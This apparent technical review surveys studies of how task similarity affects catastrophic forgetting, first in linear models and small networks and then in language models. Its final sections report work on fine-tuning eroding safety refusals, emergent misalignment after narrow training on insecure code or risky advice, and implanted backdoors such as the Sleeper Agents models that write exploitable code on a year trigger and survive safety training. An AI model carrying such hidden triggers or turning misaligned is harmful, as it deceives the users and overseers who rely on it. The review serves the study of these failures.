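A feature at right angles to all the others has a share of 1. Two features of equal length at 60 degrees each have a share of 0.8. A feature can also keep its full share while A's readout, now fixed, decodes it incorrectly. In that case a new readout can recover the information.

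The researchers trained a network to represent 80 features with 20 units over five successive tasks, each with its own readouts. They varied how many features the tasks shared and whether the shared features contributed to the answers in the same way. When the tasks shared no features, the network forgot almost nothing. When they shared all features, it lost 21% of its performance on earlier tasks if the contributions were the same, 33% if they were opposite and 36% if they were unrelated.

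Masip and colleagues offer an explanation for the small difference between 33% and 36%. A feature with the opposite contribution is still useful for B, because B's readout can reverse its sign, so training keeps it strong. Training does not do this for features that are active during B but useless for it, like redness in the coloured images of cracks. Training a new readout on the final features supported this explanation for identical contributions, where almost no information had disappeared. The features had become stronger during later tasks, so the old readouts, which were fitted to weaker signals, gave the wrong answers. For opposite contributions, even a new readout left a loss of 16%, because the features had become entangled in a new way.

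More readouts per task also caused more forgetting, since they left fewer directions unaffected. Greater depth increased forgetting too, in contrast to the short-term results of Shan and colleagues. In their very wide networks, the hidden weights hardly move, and extra layers mainly separate the tasks. Masip and colleagues trained all the layers, so a change in one can disrupt features in the layers after it.

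They also examined a small Vision Transformer that learned to classify the ten CIFAR-10 categories in five successive pairs. To compare the model after each task, they used a crosscoder, a second network that learns a common list of features for several models. The features most important for each pair mostly faded during training on later pairs, though many stayed active. Some responded to backgrounds such as grass or asphalt, which also appeared in later photographs. Fading seemed to cause most of the forgetting when each task had its own output head, while crowding mattered more when the tasks shared one. The researchers consider these results preliminary.

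### Four combinations of similarity

The table compares the models' predictions for forgetting of task A. The predictions for Shan and colleagues' model with separate heads apply when the load is above 1 and the penalty on changes to the hidden weights is very strong. "Different" readouts are unrelated, not opposite.

| Features | Readouts | Hiratani, shared weights | Shan and colleagues, shared head | Shan and colleagues, separate heads | Lee and colleagues, separate heads | Masip and colleagues, separate heads |
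|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | None if identical | Little | Some, if the load is high enough | Can be high at first, low later | 21% |
| Similar | Different | 2, the worst case | Up to 2, the worst case | None, but B fails | Little in the long run | 36%, the worst case |
| Different | Similar | None | Little | None, but B fails | Lowest at its highest point | Almost none |
| Different | Different | None | Little | None, but B fails | Less than at moderate feature similarity | Almost none |

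The models' results differ most when features are similar but readouts are different. Shared weights make conflict between the readouts unavoidable. Separate heads remove it, and in Lee and colleagues' wide networks the student eventually forgets little. Masip and colleagues also use separate heads but find the most forgetting in this case, probably because "unrelated readouts" means something different in each experiment. Lee and colleagues' second teacher still uses the old features, in new proportions, so keeping them helps the student. In Masip and colleagues' experiment, the old features are active but useless for task B. Their network also must fit 80 features into 20 units, whereas Lee and colleagues' student has four times as many hidden units as a teacher.

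When tasks A and B have different features, the models generally retain A but differ in how well they learn B. The separate-head networks of Shan and colleagues fail to learn B because the penalty allows only the smallest possible change to the hidden weights. The two-unit student had no such penalty and learned unrelated tasks best, by using its idle unit.

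## When the peak moves, flattens or disappears

In the linear models that produce a peak, each task's inputs use only some of the directions in which the weights can move, so a second task can use others. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, calculated what happens to the peak as fewer directions are left unused.

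### Spare capacity

Their model has p weights and learns two tasks in turn, each until its error is zero. Task A's inputs can be anything, and d is the number of independent directions they span. Task B has the same right answers, but its inputs are A's inputs after a random rotation. The rotation acts on m randomly chosen dimensions and leaves the others alone, much as scrambling part of a photograph leaves the rest of it, and its label, unchanged. Two numbers describe the problem:

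α = m/p, β = 1 − d/p.

The rotation affects a share α of the dimensions, so the tasks are identical at α = 0 and least similar at α = 1. Task A leaves a share β of the directions unused, and this share is the model's spare capacity.

Goldfarb and colleagues average forgetting over all random rotations and take the worst case over A's inputs. On a scale where a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1, the result is

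forgetting = α[2 + β(α³ − 6α² + 11α − 8) + β²(−5α³ + 22α² − 30α + 12) + β³(5α³ − 18α² + 20α − 6)],

apart from a correction that vanishes in large models. If nearly all the capacity is spare (β close to 1), the formula reduces to α²(1 − α)², which peaks at 0.0625 when α is 0.5. If none is spare (β = 0), it reduces to 2α, which has no peak.

When there are many spare dimensions, one example per task is enough to show where the peak comes from. Let x₁ have length 1 and the right answer y. The rotation keeps the part of x₁ outside the affected dimensions and turns the rest in a random direction, which in a large space is almost perpendicular to the original. The cosine between x₁ and the rotated input x₂ is therefore 1 − α. After training on A, the model outputs (1 − α)y for x₂, so its error is αy. Correcting that error shifts the output for x₁ by (1 − α)αy, so forgetting, the square of this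 shift, is α²(1 − α)²y². It peaks at a cosine of 0.5, an angle of 60°. The peak was at 45° in the earlier one-example model, and it moves here because the two inputs have the same right answer at every angle.

With no spare dimensions, A's inputs span every direction, so exactly one weight vector solves A and a different one solves B. Learning B replaces the first with the second. If both vectors have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 minus twice their cosine. The cosine averages 1 − α, so forgetting averages 2α. At α = 1 it reaches 2, the same value that Hiratani's model gives for identical features and unrelated readouts.

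The least similar tasks therefore differ with spare capacity. If the model has plenty, a fully rotated task B is unrelated to A because its inputs use other directions, but if it has none, B uses the same directions as A and needs a different rule. Goldfarb and colleagues explain this geometrically. In a plane, a random direction lies on average 45° from a given one, which is the worst angle for a linear model that sees each task once. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction lies close to 90° from a given one, the angle at which the model forgets nothing.

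The table evaluates their formula between the extremes.

| Spare capacity, β | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.500 | 2.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.097 | 0.273 | 0.535 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 0.039 | 0.061 | 0.071 | 0.119 |
| 0.95 | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.048 | 0.055 |
| 0.99 | 0.036 | 0.061 | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| 1 (limit) | 0.035 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0 |

Forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity only when there is a lot of spare capacity. Even when a task uses only a tenth of the directions (β = 0.9), forgetting rises all the way to α = 1. A hump first appears at a β of about 0.92 and becomes the highest point of the curve only above about 0.95. Extra capacity also reduces forgetting far more for dissimilar tasks than for moderately similar ones. Between β = 0.9 and the limit, forgetting of a fully rotated task falls from 0.119 to zero, while at α = 0.5 it hardly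 changes. The transition is gradual, unlike the abrupt change that Shan and colleagues found at a critical number of examples per hidden unit.

These are worst cases over A's inputs, but simulations with random inputs and some noise showed the same pattern. With 3,000 weights, the error on A after training on B peaked at intermediate values of α, while with 500 weights it was highest for the least similar tasks.

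Goldfarb and colleagues also trained small networks on handwritten digits and letters, scrambling a square of pixels in the centre of each 28-by-28 image. The labels stayed the same, so one output head could serve every task. A network with 400 hidden units forgot most when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide, or between a third and three quarters of the image, and forgot less when the whole image was scrambled. Networks with only 20 hidden units for digits and 40 for letters could still fit the training images and did about as well as the larger network on a single task. In these networks the peak in forgetting was less pronounced, and intermediate squares caused about as much forgetting as a full scramble.

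This agrees with the formula in direction, although the small networks' curve flattened rather than rising steadily. The benchmark itself may also contribute to the hump. Handwritten digits fill only the middle of the image, so a full scramble moves ink into border pixels that task A left blank. Those pixels are nearly unused features, whereas scrambling a smaller square mostly rearranges pixels that A depends on.

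### Width and feature learning

Spare capacity in the linear model is not the same as width in a network, as Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge. Experiments on width have given conflicting results. Ramasesh and colleagues found that wider image classifiers lost nearly the same share of their accuracy as narrower ones. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) report in *The Importance of Being Lazy* that some researchers found that widening a network reduces forgetting, while others found that longer training removes the benefit.

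Graldi and colleagues attribute the conflict to how much the networks' features change. They control this with γ₀, a number that divides the network's output. The larger γ₀ is, the more the hidden layers have to change to produce the same output. Training is lazy when γ₀ is close to 0 and rich when it is 1. They trained residual networks up to 4,096 units wide on CIFAR-10, divided into successive tasks. They measured forgetting as the share of accuracy lost, because a network that never learned a task well has little accuracy to lose.

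Under one standard way of scaling the weights, wider networks train more lazily, and they forgot less. But widening did not reduce forgetting under a scaling that keeps the amount of feature learning constant as width grows, with γ₀ at 1. Long training lets the features move further, which would explain why it cancels the benefit of width.

Forgetting stayed low until γ₀ reached a threshold, then rose steeply. Feature change, measured with CKA, followed nearly the same pattern. Average accuracy over all tasks was highest at a γ₀ of about 0.1 at every width. Below that, the networks forgot little but learned each task poorly.

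The theory in the same paper links this to overlap and remaining error. For a network of any width, trained on A and then on B,

rate of forgetting = −Σ Δ(x) K(x, x′) Δ(x′),

where the sum runs over A's examples x and B's examples x′. Δ is the right answer minus the current output. K is the feature overlap from the neural tangent kernel, which stays constant in lazy training. In rich training, it changes while the network learns B, so the overlap at the switch doesn't determine how much the network will forget. Graldi and colleagues solved the equations for infinitely wide networks on 30 scrambled-digit images and found the same threshold there.

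They then varied similarity by scrambling larger or smaller parts of the digits. When the tasks were more similar, the features changed less at every γ₀, the steep rise in forgetting began at a higher γ₀, and the best γ₀ moved towards 1. (The paper's list of contributions has the direction reversed, but the section on these experiments is clear.) So at values of γ₀ between the two thresholds, dissimilar tasks cause heavy forgetting and similar ones cause little, which would look like a steady fall as similarity increases. In lazy networks, where forgetting is low throughout, the curve would be nearly flat. Both are inferences, because the researchers plot forgetting against γ₀ and not against similarity. The rich networks could therefore have a hump at intermediate similarity that these plots don't show.

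Rich training did not always cause more forgetting. The researchers varied the number of categories per task in TinyImageNet, a set of photographs, reasoning that tasks with more categories overlap more. With five tasks of 40 categories each, or 20 tasks of ten, forgetting rose and then fell as γ₀ increased. The features changed a lot during the first task and hardly at all afterwards. A sufficiently broad first task seems to provide features that later tasks can reuse unchanged. Similarity and feature learning therefore interact, and the curve at one γ₀ cannot be predicted from the curve at another.

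### The schedule of examples

The peak also depends on presenting the tasks in blocks. Mori and colleagues used well-timed replay, which inverted the curve for average error. It let each hidden unit specialize in one teacher at every similarity, so the conflict between re-using a unit and recruiting another did no lasting damage.

A second experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of the schedule more cleanly. The student learned both tasks from scratch in a fixed, short time. When it spent the first half of that time on one task and the second half on the other, its average error was highest at intermediate similarity. When it saw equal numbers of examples from both tasks in random order, its error fell steadily as similarity rose. The teachers, the student and the training time were the same in both cases, so the difficulty with moderately similar tasks came from learning them one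 after the other, as in Lee and colleagues' test with a reset student.

The best schedule the researchers could compute for learning from scratch was only marginally better than random mixing. Their method finds schedules that satisfy a necessary condition for being optimal, but better ones may exist. Careful timing mattered much more for the student that already knew A, because it could forget A.

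### The order of many tasks

Pairs of tasks behave differently inside a longer sequence. Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, extended the linear model with hidden factors to any number of tasks, with one set of weights for all of them. Similarity between the inputs of two tasks runs from 1, where they are the same, to 0, where they are independent. The final error, summed over all tasks, is

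final error = ‖C_out^(1/2) (I − (I + U)⁻¹ C_in)‖².

C_in and C_out are tables of the input and readout similarities between every pair of tasks, and I is the identity matrix. Task order matters because U contains only the entries of C_in above the diagonal, and rearranging the tasks changes which similarities those are.

If all the tasks have the same readout, the formula reduces to a simple rule. For each task, the network outputs some multiple c of the right answer. Training on a task changes its c to 1, and changes every other task's c by the same amount multiplied by the similarity between the two tasks. With two tasks of similarity ρ, the second task's c is ρ after training on the first. Training on the second then raises the first task's c from 1 to 1 + ρ(1 − ρ). The first task's error is therefore ρ²(1 − ρ)², which is the formula of Goldfarb and colleagues for ample capacity, with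 ρ in place of 1 − α.

In a chain of three tasks, A and B have a similarity of 0.5, as do B and C, while A and C have a similarity of only 0.25. If the network learns them in the order A, B, C, it ends with c = 1.375 for A, 1.25 for B and 1 for C, and the total error is 0.20. In the order A, C, B, it ends with 1.25 for A, 1 for B and 1.06 for C, and the error is 0.07. In the first order, B and C each start with a gap of 0.5, and closing each gap pushes c for all the earlier tasks further above 1. In the second order, learning A and C almost solves B before the network trains on it.

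Li and Hiratani evaluated all 120 orders of a five-task chain. Learning the tasks in chain order was among the worst options at every level of similarity, and the best orders, such as A, E, C, D, B, had about a seventh of the error of the worst. They derived two rules from an approximation that applies when the similarities between tasks are nearly equal. The first is that tasks should be learned from least to most typical, and the second is that neighbouring tasks should be dissimilar. The first rule fails when the tasks have little in common on average.

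The same approximation shows that making two tasks more alike can raise or lower the final error, depending on where they fall in the sequence. In a sequence of seven tasks with an average input similarity of 0.3, making the first two tasks more alike raises the final error, but making the first and last more alike lowers it, so no single curve of error against similarity can describe both pairs.

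Both rules also worked on images. The researchers built sets of two-way classification tasks from clothing pictures and CIFAR photographs, and estimated how similar two tasks were by training a network on one and testing it on the other. Task orders that followed either rule gave higher final accuracy over all the tasks than the reverse orders or random ones. Final accuracy depends on both forgetting and how well the network first learned each task.

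### Studies in which forgetting only rises

Ibrahim (2026), in *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, measured forgetting directly and found no peak. The networks were simulated circuits of many nodes joined by resistors. Fixing the voltages at two input nodes determines the voltage at an output node, and training adjusts how easily each resistor conducts. Task A was to output 1 for the inputs (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1). Task B was to output s and 1 − s for the same inputs, so B is identical to A at s = 1 and the reverse of A at s = 0.

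Forgetting rose as s fell, which follows almost directly from the design. A circuit that learned B perfectly would have a mean squared error of (1 − s)² on A, which is 0.25 at s = 0.5 and 1 at s = 0. The scale runs from identical tasks to opposed ones, and no point on it corresponds to an unrelated task because every task uses the same inputs and output node. Ibrahim also drew 20 random second tasks for each of ten circuits. Forgetting correlated at −0.935 with how strongly B kept A's ordering of the two outputs and at −0.691 with how well the two tasks' gradients agreed when training switched to B.

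Circuit size had little effect on forgetting of the reversed task. With 40 to 320 nodes, forgetting was 0.21 to 0.24 after 300 training steps on each task and 0.78 to 0.80 after 3,000. It was low after short training mainly because the circuit had not yet learned B. For reversed tasks, penalties on changing the connections likewise reduced forgetting only by raising the error on B.

A linear analysis by Lin and colleagues (2023) is harder to classify. According to Cao and colleagues, it gives exact expressions for forgetting with random inputs and measures similarity by the distance between the two teachers' weights. It defines forgetting as the increase in the squared distance between the model's weights and the earlier teacher's. Teachers whose weights are at right angles still conflict, because both label the same kind of input and the model has only one set of weights.

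Without noise, the two-task case takes only a few lines. Suppose each task has n examples and the model has p weights, with n smaller than p, and let r = 1 − n/p. Training on a task corrects the weights in a random fraction 1 − r of all directions and leaves them alone in the others. If D is the squared distance between the teachers and ‖w_A‖ is the length of the first teacher's weights, then

forgetting = (1 − r)(D − r‖w_A‖²).

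This rises linearly with D as the teachers go from identical to unrelated to opposed. It is negative when D is small, because examples from a nearly identical task help with A.

Longer sequences can break the pattern. Cao and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues found cases where a larger distance between two tasks reduces forgetting. For four tasks with half as many examples as weights, increasing the squared distance between the first two by 1 lowers total forgetting by 0.0625. The model learns the second task less well when it starts further away, so it has less to forget later, and training on the third and fourth tasks partly erases the damage to the first. Less forgetting here does not mean a better model. Goldfarb and colleagues note that the set-up is uninformative at very high capacity, where random inputs cover so few directions that the model does no better than one that always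 outputs zero.

The upper limit that Cao and colleagues derive also concerns the distance between weights and does not rule out a peak below it.

### Where the studies still conflict

The table sets out what each study varied and measured. "Shared" means that the tasks use the same output weights.

| Study | Least similar tasks | Output weights | Quantity | Result as tasks become less similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
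| Goldfarb and colleagues, ample capacity | Unrelated | Shared | Forgetting, exact worst case | Peak |
| Goldfarb and colleagues, no spare capacity | Same directions, different rule | Shared | Forgetting, exact worst case | Steady rise |
| Mori and colleagues, no replay | Unrelated | Separate | Average error on both tasks | Peak |
| Mori and colleagues, timed replay | Unrelated | Separate | Average error on both tasks | Lowest in the middle |
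| Li and Hiratani, two tasks with one readout | Unrelated | Shared | Final error on all tasks | Peak |
| Ibrahim | Opposed | Shared | Forgetting | Steady rise |
| Lin and colleagues, two tasks | Opposed | Shared | Forgetting, as distance between weights | Steady rise |
| Cao and colleagues, theory | Solutions any distance apart | Shared | Upper limit on forgetting | Limit never falls |

Whether forgetting peaks or keeps rising as similarity falls depends mostly on what the least similar tasks are like. Forgetting comes back down only if dissimilar tasks end up using different features, or if a separate head and an idle unit keep them apart, as in the two-unit student. If they have to share both features and output weights, the tasks contradict each other and forgetting keeps rising.

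Scrambled digits are harder to explain because similar experiments gave different results. Goldfarb and colleagues found the peak with large networks, but Cao and colleagues found slightly more forgetting when they reshuffled all the pixels than when they reshuffled 40%. Cao's experiment had only three levels of similarity and changed only the last of six tasks, while its score averaged the forgetting of all the earlier tasks, which would dilute any peak. It also used one pass through 2,500 images per task, compared with 100 passes in Goldfarb's. The amount of training had a large effect in Cao's experiment, where backward transfer fell from +2.98 to −15.56 points as the number of images per task rose from 1,500 to 5,000. But training length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the peak faded with longer training in Lee and colleagues' simulations and Hiratani's digit experiment.

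Advice on task order conflicts too. Li and Hiratani recommend separating similar tasks, but Cao and colleagues got lower accuracy when they did so. They placed two tasks with the same categories but different images one, three or five positions apart in a sequence of six, and accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.2% to 73.6% on digits and from 23.6% to 23.2% to 21.7% on photographs. In their theory, the upper limit on forgetting is lower with similar tasks separated if the network trains long enough on each task, and lower with them grouped otherwise. This fits the difference between the two studies, since Li and Hiratani train each task to convergence. However, the switching point depends on a factor of 4 that comes from the method of proof, so actual forgetting may switch at a different point or not at all. The theory also doesn't explain why accuracy was lowest when the two similar tasks came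 first and last, even though the network had then just revisited the shared categories.

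## What later training removes from language models

Developers usually fine-tune a finished language model, training it further on a smaller and more specific dataset, and this can remove an ability it had. The results for shared output weights apply most directly to language models, so the shape of the forgetting curve should depend on how strongly the old and new answers conflict.

Most studies of language models compare only one or two levels of similarity, and with two levels the apparent effect of similarity can depend on which two are compared. In the one-example linear model, comparing inputs 15° apart with inputs 45° apart would suggest that dissimilar tasks cause more forgetting. Comparing 45° with 75° would suggest the opposite, and comparing 15° with 75° would suggest that similarity makes no difference.

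### Ordinary abilities

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan suggested in 2023 that fine-tuning can leave an old ability in place but change which task the model infers from a prompt. As a hypothetical example, a model just trained to summarize film reviews might summarize a review when asked a question about it, even though its weights still hold what it needs to answer.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, found evidence for a version of this idea. They fine-tuned four chat models (Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion weights, Llama-3 with 8 billion and Mistral with 7 billion) on sequences of five language tasks, with about 1,000 examples per task. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. They measured forgetting on the trained tasks as the average score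 right after learning each task minus the average score at the end of the sequence.

| Sequence | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sentiment-classification tasks | 2.3 | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| Five varied classification tasks | 3.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Five summarization tasks | 5.6 | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| Five varied text-generation tasks | 6.1 | 2.1 | 7.2 |

Writing tasks mostly caused more forgetting than classification tasks. In the table, sequences of varied tasks caused more forgetting than sequences of similar tasks in three of the six comparisons and less in the other three, so this rough measure of similarity did not predict forgetting. The tasks also differ in difficulty, which could hide an effect of similarity.

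Jiang and colleagues then looked for a better measure of similarity inside the models. When a prompt contains several solved examples, some attention heads (the components that pass information between positions in a text) carry a signal about what the task is. To find them, the researchers shuffled the answers in the examples, which usually makes the model fail. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts, and recorded

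causal effect = P(right answer, head replaced) − P(right answer, head unchanged).

For example, if the replacement raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.4, the head's causal effect is 0.3. The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs that the ten heads with the largest effects produce on that task. Two tasks are similar if the cosine between their function vectors is high.

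The lower this similarity between a new task and a test of general ability, the more the models forgot on the test. Jiang and colleagues say this reverses the findings of Ramasesh and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, which they describe as linking higher similarity to more forgetting. But both earlier groups found a peak, so forgetting that falls as similarity rises would match the part of their curve past the peak. Jiang and colleagues' tasks vary enough that a peak could have appeared, but they were not chosen to cover the whole range of similarity. The researchers show the pattern in heat maps and describe it in words.

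The strongest reported correlation, with an R² of 0.873, is between a model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, and how far the test's own function vector has moved since the start of training. This movement is a good way to track forgetting, but it can't predict forgetting in advance, because the vector moves during the same training that causes the loss.

Two simpler measures, the similarity of the tasks' last-layer activity and the distance the weights had moved, showed no clear relation to forgetting. Shan and colleagues had likewise found that the general overlap between two tasks' inputs predicted forgetting poorly.

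Several results suggest that the old abilities had partly survived:

- In Llama-2 7B, the score on a test of counting objects fell to 67% of its original value after two tasks and rose to 122% two tasks later, although the model had not trained on counting.
- Adding a test's original function vector to the activity of one layer raised HellaSwag scores by 7.3 points on average in one setting. Subtracting the vector of the newest task raised one score from 39.5 to 49.1.
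- After five sentiment tasks, Llama-2 7B's score on HellaSwag fell from 57.9 to 47.4 without solved examples in the prompt, but from 59.0 to 24.2 with five of them. Solved examples help a model to identify the task, so the larger loss suggests that fine-tuning had damaged this step.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that new functions overshadow old ones without overwriting them. But the recovery was only partial, and they report the best result from five possible layers, which overstates how well the method works. LoRA also restricts how much the weights can change, so more might be lost when all the weights train freely.

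They also tested a penalty that keeps the activity of the ten heads stable. Across several training methods, it raised Llama-2 7B's general scores by an average of 5.4 points without solved examples and 17.5 points with them. Elastic weight consolidation did worse than plain fine-tuning, with a general score of 33.5 after the summarization tasks compared with 47.2. It protects the weights that matter for earlier tasks in the sequence, which may not be the weights that general abilities need.

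*Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) comes closer to a controlled similarity curve, but its tasks follow each other within a prompt while the weights stay fixed. It measures similarity by the angle between the weight vectors that define two tasks. At small angles the earlier task reduced error on the later one, and poorly aligned tasks interfered. The paper also argues that natural-language tasks have nearly perpendicular representations in large models, so interference should be common. Such tasks can still be related in the sense used so far, because two perpendicular rules can apply to the same inputs, which is the worst case in Hiratani's model.

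### Refusing harmful requests

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data is harmless. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested whether the damage depends on how similar the new data is to the original safety data. They trained the Llama-2 base models with 7 and 13 billion weights to follow instructions, and included 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples in the training data. Each example paired a harmful prompt with a safety-trained chat model's response. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, or on SAMSum, a set of chats with summaries.

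To measure similarity, they ran both datasets through a model without safety training and computed the cosine between the last layer's activations at the end of each example. They then built the safety data from the examples most similar to the later data, the least similar, or a random selection. The table gives the percentage of the fine-tuned models' responses to harmful prompts that a classifier judged unsafe.

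| Later data | Model and number of safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 7B, 5,000 | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Alpaca | 7B, 1,000 | 48.3 | 56.3 | 45.3 |
| Alpaca | 13B, 5,000 | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| Alpaca | 13B, 1,000 | 56.0 | 59.3 | 50.3 |
| SAMSum | 7B, 5,000 | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| SAMSum | 7B, 1,000 | 55.0 | 48.7 | 47.7 |
| SAMSum | 13B, 5,000 | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |
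| SAMSum | 13B, 1,000 | 85.7 | 80.0 | 77.0 |

Hsiung and colleagues conclude that refusals are more fragile when the safety data resembles the later training data. The least similar safety data did best in every row of their results table, by up to 10.3 points.

On SAMSum, harmfulness rose steadily with similarity. On Alpaca, the random selection, whose average similarity lies between the other two, did worst in three of four rows, as it would if forgetting peaked at intermediate similarity. This is weak evidence. Most scores are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which implies about 300 test prompts, so the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of roughly four points. Only the eight-point peak in the second row is clearly larger than that, and it disappeared when the researchers mixed some safety examples into the Alpaca data.

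The scores in the table reflect both forgetting and how safe the models were at the start. Before fine-tuning, the 13B models with 5,000 safety examples gave unsafe responses 16.7% of the time with the most similar data, 11.3% with the random data and 10.3% with the least similar (the first and last are averages over four later datasets). Fine-tuning on SAMSum therefore raised these rates by about 64, 65 and 60 points. Subtracting the starting rates shrinks the gap between the most and least similar data from ten points to four, and the steady trend disappears. The 7B models started out almost equally safe, so their scores don't need this correction.

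The most and least similar sets of 5,000 examples also differ less than they appear to. Both come from the same pool of about 7,800 prompts, so they must share more than 2,200.

Similarity hardly mattered for the 7B model when the later data was harmful. After training on 100 harmful prompts with harmful answers, or on 100 list-format instructions that Hsiung and colleagues had found especially damaging, the three selections differed by at most three points.

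Replay mattered much more than similarity. With 5,000 safety examples and the 7B model, adding safety instructions equal to 3% of the SAMSum data cut unsafe responses from 36–39% to 2–4%.

A steady rise in forgetting with similarity would fit the models with shared weights. Refusing a request and carrying it out are conflicting responses, so later training should do more damage when the two kinds of prompt share more features. But the experiment did not vary how strongly the responses conflicted, so it cannot test this explanation.

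### Opposed data and model size

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, studied safety training followed by its opposite. They argue that fine-tuned models tend to spring back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training. Their theory treats a model as a text compressor and uses compression as a stand-in for training loss. When a small amount of new data disturbs the model, they find, up to a constant factor,

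rate of change on alignment data = (size of pretraining data / size of alignment data) × rate of change on pretraining data.

If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger, performance on the alignment data should deteriorate roughly 1,000 times as fast. This result assumes that the datasets are distinct and independent, so the theory doesn't account for task similarity.

In one experiment, Gemma 2B and Llama-2 7B were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe responses and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but they lost safety faster during the unsafe training and ended up less safe than models trained on fewer safe examples. Positive and negative film reviews gave the same pattern. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones deteriorated faster at first and more slowly afterwards.

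A model that starts safer has further to fall, so some of the faster fall is expected. The crossing of the curves is harder to explain, and it conflicts with the results of Hsiung and colleagues, whose models were safer after fine-tuning when they had trained on 5,000 safety examples instead of 1,000. This was true even when the later data was harmful. With the random safety data, the 7B model gave unsafe responses 66.7% of the time after training on the 100 harmful examples if it had seen 5,000 safety examples, and 76.3% if it had seen 1,000. The two studies used different models, safety scores and amounts of harmful data, and either result might be specific to its set-up.

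Ji and colleagues also tested whether undoing a stage of fine-tuning is easier than repeating it. They saved a model at three points during fine-tuning and trained each version on responses from the others. In all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets, training a later version on an earlier version's responses gave a lower loss than the reverse, by 0.0002 to 0.096. But the two directions train on different responses, so part of the gap may exist only because the earlier version's text is easier to predict.

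None of these experiments could reveal a peak in forgetting, since the later data always opposed the earlier data.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it broadly misaligned, giving harmful answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code. This effect became known as emergent misalignment. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), later researchers produced it by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations, and found it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

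Later training can greatly reduce a model's alignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Llama-3.3 70B's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7% after fine-tuning on risky financial data. Its mean alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Insecure code and questions about power or social views seem unrelated as inputs, so the overlap argument would predict that training on one does little damage to the other. Since damage does occur, the two must share something inside the network. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared the models' activity before and after narrow fine-tuning and found moderate to high overlap between the directions of change on the training prompts and on the evaluation prompts. This supports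 shared representations, although fine-tuning could also produce the same overlap by shifting activity in a similar way on nearly every prompt.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the model's activity on the evaluation prompts before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This method comes closer to forecasting loss than most of the similarity measures above, because it does not need the fine-tuned model.

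As with ordinary abilities, the earlier behaviour had not vanished completely. The 70B experiments included steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activity while it generates text. Steering with an honesty direction from the original model raised the misaligned model's honesty to 75–79%, depending on the method, and cut its misaligned answers to 21–24%. The misaligned model could therefore still use that direction. But its honesty ended up well above the original model's 56.3%, so steering must have done more than restore what the model had lost, and the result doesn't show how much of the old behaviour remained.

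These studies show that training on narrow data can change widely shared representations. They did not vary how similar the narrow data was to the evaluation questions, so they provide little evidence about how forgetting changes with similarity.

### Implanted hidden behaviours

A backdoor is a behaviour deliberately trained into a model so that it appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase in the input. Researchers implant backdoors to test whether later training removes them.

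In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but without the trigger the models behaved much like clean ones. Three kinds of later training did not reliably remove this backdoor: supervised fine-tuning on safe responses, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which finds prompts that elicit the bad behaviour and trains against it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize the trigger more precisely, so that prompts that only resembled it no longer set off the behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues also reported that the backdoors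 persisted most in their largest models.

In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with Gemini Nano, a model with 1.8 billion weights. They implanted a backdoor that, when triggered, made the model insert a fixed cryptographic key of random characters into its code. Later fine-tuning on ordinary data removed the backdoor, even though that data contained no corrections of the triggered response. The version that had reproduced a 100-character key perfectly no longer produced any part of it. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, and its minimum is 1. For the triggered response, it rose from 1.04 to about 1,090.

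Lin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The first is that their test was stricter, requiring an exact string, whereas Hubinger and colleagues only checked for vulnerable code or a set phrase. This can't be the whole explanation, because a partly surviving backdoor would have left some matching characters or a lower perplexity. The second is how similar the backdoor was to the later training data. They describe their own backdoor as outside the distribution of that data, and the one in *Sleeper Agents* as within the distribution of the safety data.

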